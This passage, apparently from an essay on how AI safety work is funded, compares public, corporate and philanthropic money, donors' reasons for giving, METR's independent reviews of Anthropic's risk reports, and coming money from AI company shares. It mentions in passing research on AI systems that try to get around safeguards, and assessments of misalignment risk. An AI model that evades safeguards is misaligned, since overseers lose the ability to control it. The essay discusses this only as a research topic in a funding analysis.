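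OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27m fund. If that total includes Amazon's credits, the two companies together supplied nearly two fifths. Someone adding up government spending could easily count the whole £27m as public money. Estimates of company spending based on the sizes of safety teams would leave out the companies' contributions to the fund.

Computing credits also make funding harder to measure. The government is putting £100m into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200m in credits for using their models. The credits are nominally worth up to twice the public money, but they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so most of the money and credits would fall outside a narrow count of AI safety funding.

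### Whether public money could replace donors

People who followed the field's funding disagreed on how to count the new public money. In an online discussion of the totals for 2024, one reader estimated the British taskforce's funding at $20m, about a tenth of the field's total and a quarter of the figure for Open Philanthropy. The reader noted that nobody knew how many years the taskforce's £100m would cover. Later budgets show that $20m a year, which would have spread the money over more than six years, was much too low. Another reader classed the taskforce as governance and objected to calling all such work AI safety.

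A third reader thought government money could add to what donors do by paying for projects they could not afford. The reader pointed to the United States' effort to find and support outstanding mathematicians and physicists in the twentieth century, and argued that some programmes of that kind would not work at all without full funding, though others could be scaled down.

The British institute's early work suggests that the state was adding to donors' efforts rather than taking over from them. The taskforce's first partners in 2023 included ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, both nonprofits that the field's donors had funded. A government can set up a testing body more quickly if donors have already paid people to learn how to test models. DSIT also said the institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did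 not do.

Public money more plausibly made donors less necessary for particular kinds of work. From 2025, a researcher with a sound proposal for £500,000 of alignment research could apply to the Alignment Project, and donors who would otherwise have funded it could spend their money elsewhere. But the project's smallest grant was £50,000, more than twice the Long-Term Future Fund's typical $25,000, so someone who needed a few months' salary to try out an idea or change careers still had to look to donors.

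Governments also find it hard to fund groups that lobby them. Recipients of British government grants may not spend them on lobbying, and a minister has little reason to fund a group that campaigns against the government's AI policy. Advocacy groups account for about 80 of the roughly 500 non-technical FTEs on McAleese's list. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced models, accounts for 20 of those.

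## What donors' money was thought to be for once others were paying

In 2016 Karnofsky could justify a large grant partly on the grounds that almost nobody else would make it. By 2025 AI companies employed many safety researchers and the British government had its own institute, so that argument no longer applied to every project. People in the field gave four main reasons for donors to keep paying: the work was still neglected, companies had little commercial reason to prevent the worst harms, developers should not pay for scrutiny of themselves, and the largest donor left gaps in funding.

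### Neglect

Funders usually choose the best projects first, so an extra dollar tends to do less good as total spending grows. If a problem is serious and few people are paying to solve it, a new donor can still fund some of the best work. Ord put spending on AI safety in 2020 at $10m to $50m, which made it look like an extreme case of such a problem.

This argument weakens as other people spend more. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so an extra dollar does half as much good when the total is twice as large. McAleese counted $111m in grants for 2024, and his earlier estimate for company teams would bring the total to about $143m. By this rule, a dollar in 2024 did between a third and a fourteenth as much good as a dollar in 2020. At $1bn a year, it would do between a twentieth and a hundredth as much as in 2020.

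A more basic objection is that spending may be low because there are few good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the organization's giving. But he added that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

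Later experience suggests that the shortage of staff mattered more. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team in about a year, and its grants in that area rose from $40m in 2024 to more than $140m in 2025. Hazell, who works there, thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the rule of thumb is too pessimistic, perhaps because better AI models and more trained researchers keep making new projects possible. But the people who chose the grants also judged their impact, and most of the grants are too recent to assess.

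### Market failure

Berger and Oehlsen argued in 2025 that philanthropy often does well where markets fail, and that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in AI safety and security. As with pollution, a company that caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm, and competitors could freely use any safety research it published. Unlike the argument that safety research is neglected, this one can still hold after a large rise in company spending, because that spending may remain far below what the public would want.

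However, much safety research also helps to sell products. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic said it kept safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded Theorem, a research nonprofit that developed ways to prove AI-written code correct and has since become a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator.

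These cases narrow the argument but don't refute it. Customers will pay for code that works, but no customer gains much by paying to make a worldwide disaster slightly less likely. Companies also have little reason to publish neutral data about their industry, so Open Philanthropy funded Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing power and model abilities.

Market failure is at least as good an argument for taxes and regulation as for gifts, because governments, unlike donors, can make companies pay for precautions. But donors can act sooner. They supported Redwood Research's early work on keeping AI systems safe even if the systems try to get around the safeguards, and the British institute now does similar research. On this view, donors' money is most useful for work that governments might later take over, and donors should expect to stop paying for it.

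### Independent scrutiny

Outsiders need to check what AI developers say about the safety of their models. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to go easy on it, so someone else should pay, however much companies spend themselves.

METR, a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, tests advanced AI agents and reviews developers' safety claims. It relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organiser TED), several foundations, donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the British institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

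In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Both reviews include criticism that a company would be reluctant to pay for, but we can't tell from them whether an evaluator paid by Anthropic would have been milder.

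Donors' money did not make METR fully independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose any such removal. This improvement came from better terms of access, not from a change in who paid. METR also relies on AI companies for access to their models and large amounts of free use.

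Donors who want independent evaluation must also pay something close to company salaries. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained that the organisation competes with AI companies for staff because it has to follow the latest safety research closely enough to judge the companies' arguments.

Anthropic accepts much of the case for independence. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and should not hold shares in the company they assess. Yet a month earlier Anthropic had arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1bn in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $200m a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself thought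 pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly.

Government funding would meet the argument's main requirement, which is only that the developer should not pay. But governments also have interests in the industry. The British ministers who set up the first taskforce wanted it to spread the use of AI as well as make it safe. An evaluator with several kinds of funder is probably safer than one that depends entirely on donors or the state.

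### Gaps left by the largest donor

Around the turn of 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued instead in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that other donors could find strong projects Good Ventures had passed over. He wrote that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, on Open Philanthropy's advice, and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work.

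McAleese's count of 2024 grants supports Todd's figure. The table also includes money from the US government and from companies.

| Source of grants | AI safety grants, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m |
| National Science Foundation programme | $10m |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | $9.9m |
| Future of Life Institute | $5m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4m |
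| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | $3m |
| Manifund (an online grantmaking platform) | $1.5m |
| Other | $1m |
| Total | $111.2m |

Without the National Science Foundation and the two company programmes, the total is about $88m, of which Open Philanthropy accounts for 72%.

Todd listed the kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, outreach to secondary school students, and groups such as MIRI in the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning. Many think tanks outside the United States also did not want to appear to answer to an American funder. Foundations cannot pay for political campaigns.

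Todd guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that such groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to win funding. The fund had planned to give $5m to $15m in that round, but gave more than $19m and still left some funding gaps.

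Good Ventures may have been right to turn these projects down. A gap in one donor's portfolio is an opportunity only if the work is good, and Todd did not recommend every group he named. People also disagreed about how much the withdrawal mattered. A member of Open Philanthropy's policy staff said that the organisation had searched for years for right-of-centre groups working on AI risk, and that other donors had millions available for them but good projects were scarce. A critic answered that the staff had never met most of the people who could do such work, and that founders had little reason to start groups that the largest donor would not support. Both accounts could be partly true, because a donor known not to fund something will receive fewer good proposals for it.

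Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, largely accepted Todd's point. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that the projects it recommended to other donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next grants in the field. Some grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from one donor, so a dollar from elsewhere can let them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. The organisation was trying to attract new donors, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution. But it also admitted that it had been too slow to increase technical safety grants as AI improved, and said it was glad that a smaller fund had acted sooner.

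### The rise in giving from 2025

Coefficient Giving then increased its own commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping them find work in the field) from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1bn that year, having committed $352m in August alone.

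The $168m is more than two and a half times McAleese's $63.6m for the same donor and year. The difference more likely comes from what each figure covers than from multi-year grants, which both seem to count in full when the donor makes them. McAleese searched a public database in January 2025 for research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants never appear in that database, and others may have been added later. Its technical safety grants came to only about $40m in 2024, so most of the $168m must have gone to security and fieldbuilding, much of which McAleese may have left out.

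Both figures are correct, but comparisons depend on which one is used. The British institute appears to have had about as much money as Open Philanthropy in 2024 by McAleese's figure, but at most about half as much by Open Philanthropy's own.

The new grants include Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far, $160m for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's alignment research organisation. That nearly equals everything Coefficient Giving committed in 2024. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70m over two years, and Epoch AI $68m over three. Coefficient Giving also approved $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It decided 12 days after first talking to him. Because many of these grants last several years, grantees will spend much less than $1bn in 2026.

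Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for hurrying. Its AI safety lead had come to expect AI to transform society sooner, possibly within a few years. The organisation also expected other donors to start giving a great deal of money, and wanted groups to begin hiring early so that they could use it well. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that too few groups could use a large grant. His successors still worry about this, but they now offer existing groups larger budgets for computing and salaries, and help start new groups they think should exist.

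Several other funders have grown as well. The 2026 figures below are forecasts, and some are little more than guesses.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
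| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and its forecast comes from doubling the money it directed in the first half of the year. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments. Lightcone Commons is a new fund with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others, so some money may be counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Its $250m is a guess at how much of a planned $1bn will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. A narrow count of AI safety funding would exclude much of this work.

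Even so, donors gave far more to other causes. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving put philanthropic spending on limiting climate change at $9bn to $15bn in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450m to $750m for AI safety and security, at least five times the $88m in McAleese's count. Using McAleese's figure, climate giving was 100 to 170 times larger. If Coefficient Giving commits $1bn in 2026, that alone will bring the ratio below 15, unless climate giving has grown since 2023. The comparison shows that donors could afford to give more to AI safety, but not how much they should give, because the two problems may differ in how much good another dollar does.

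### Money from AI company shares

Donors expect much of the next money to come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the listing price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares. If stockholders approve, it plans to put 5% of its own shares, worth about $75bn at that price, into a public benefit fund.

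Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. Anthropic's example of a use for its fund was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Still, 1% of the founders' pledges would be about $1.1bn, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

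Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how investors valued those companies. A fall in share prices could leave evaluators short of money just when a company under financial pressure was tempted to cut corners. One forum contributor recalled that people left their jobs to start safety organisations when FTX's money appeared, and that a few months later, after FTX collapsed, many more applicants were competing for the old level of funding. The same contributor noted that Anthropic, unlike FTX, has a real business. Donors who sell their shares early can also protect later grants from a fall in the price.

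Holding AI company shares through a charity removes only part of a funder's conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, and a spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. The OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict on a larger scale, since its stake in OpenAI was worth about $220bn when investors valued the company at $850bn.

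New donors may also share their former employer's outlook. Some people in the field expect Anthropic's staff to favour technical research over campaigns to slow AI down, and Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. However, individuals can use their own money to support lobbying and campaigns that a foundation cannot legally fund. It is unclear whether many Anthropic employees will want to support the company's critics.

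Other critics, such as the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, object that a few rich donors have too much influence over the debate about AI. Coefficient Giving's defenders can point to its record of funding people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen mention two studies, by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, that reached conflicting results on whether language models help people make biological weapons. They also describe an essay contest whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the organisation's views on AI risk. These are good examples of tolerance, but the donor still chose which questions to pay people to study.

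More donors would be a better answer, and Coefficient Giving's share of the giving by the seven funders listed above is forecast to fall from 72% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. However, nearly a third of the money expected from the other funders in 2026 comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on the success of an AI company. The field could therefore replace some of its dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna with dependence on the companies it is supposed to watch.

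METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees only partly limits its dependence on AI companies. Its supporters include donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. If METR also refused money from investors in AI companies, it would be more independent but have far fewer potential donors.
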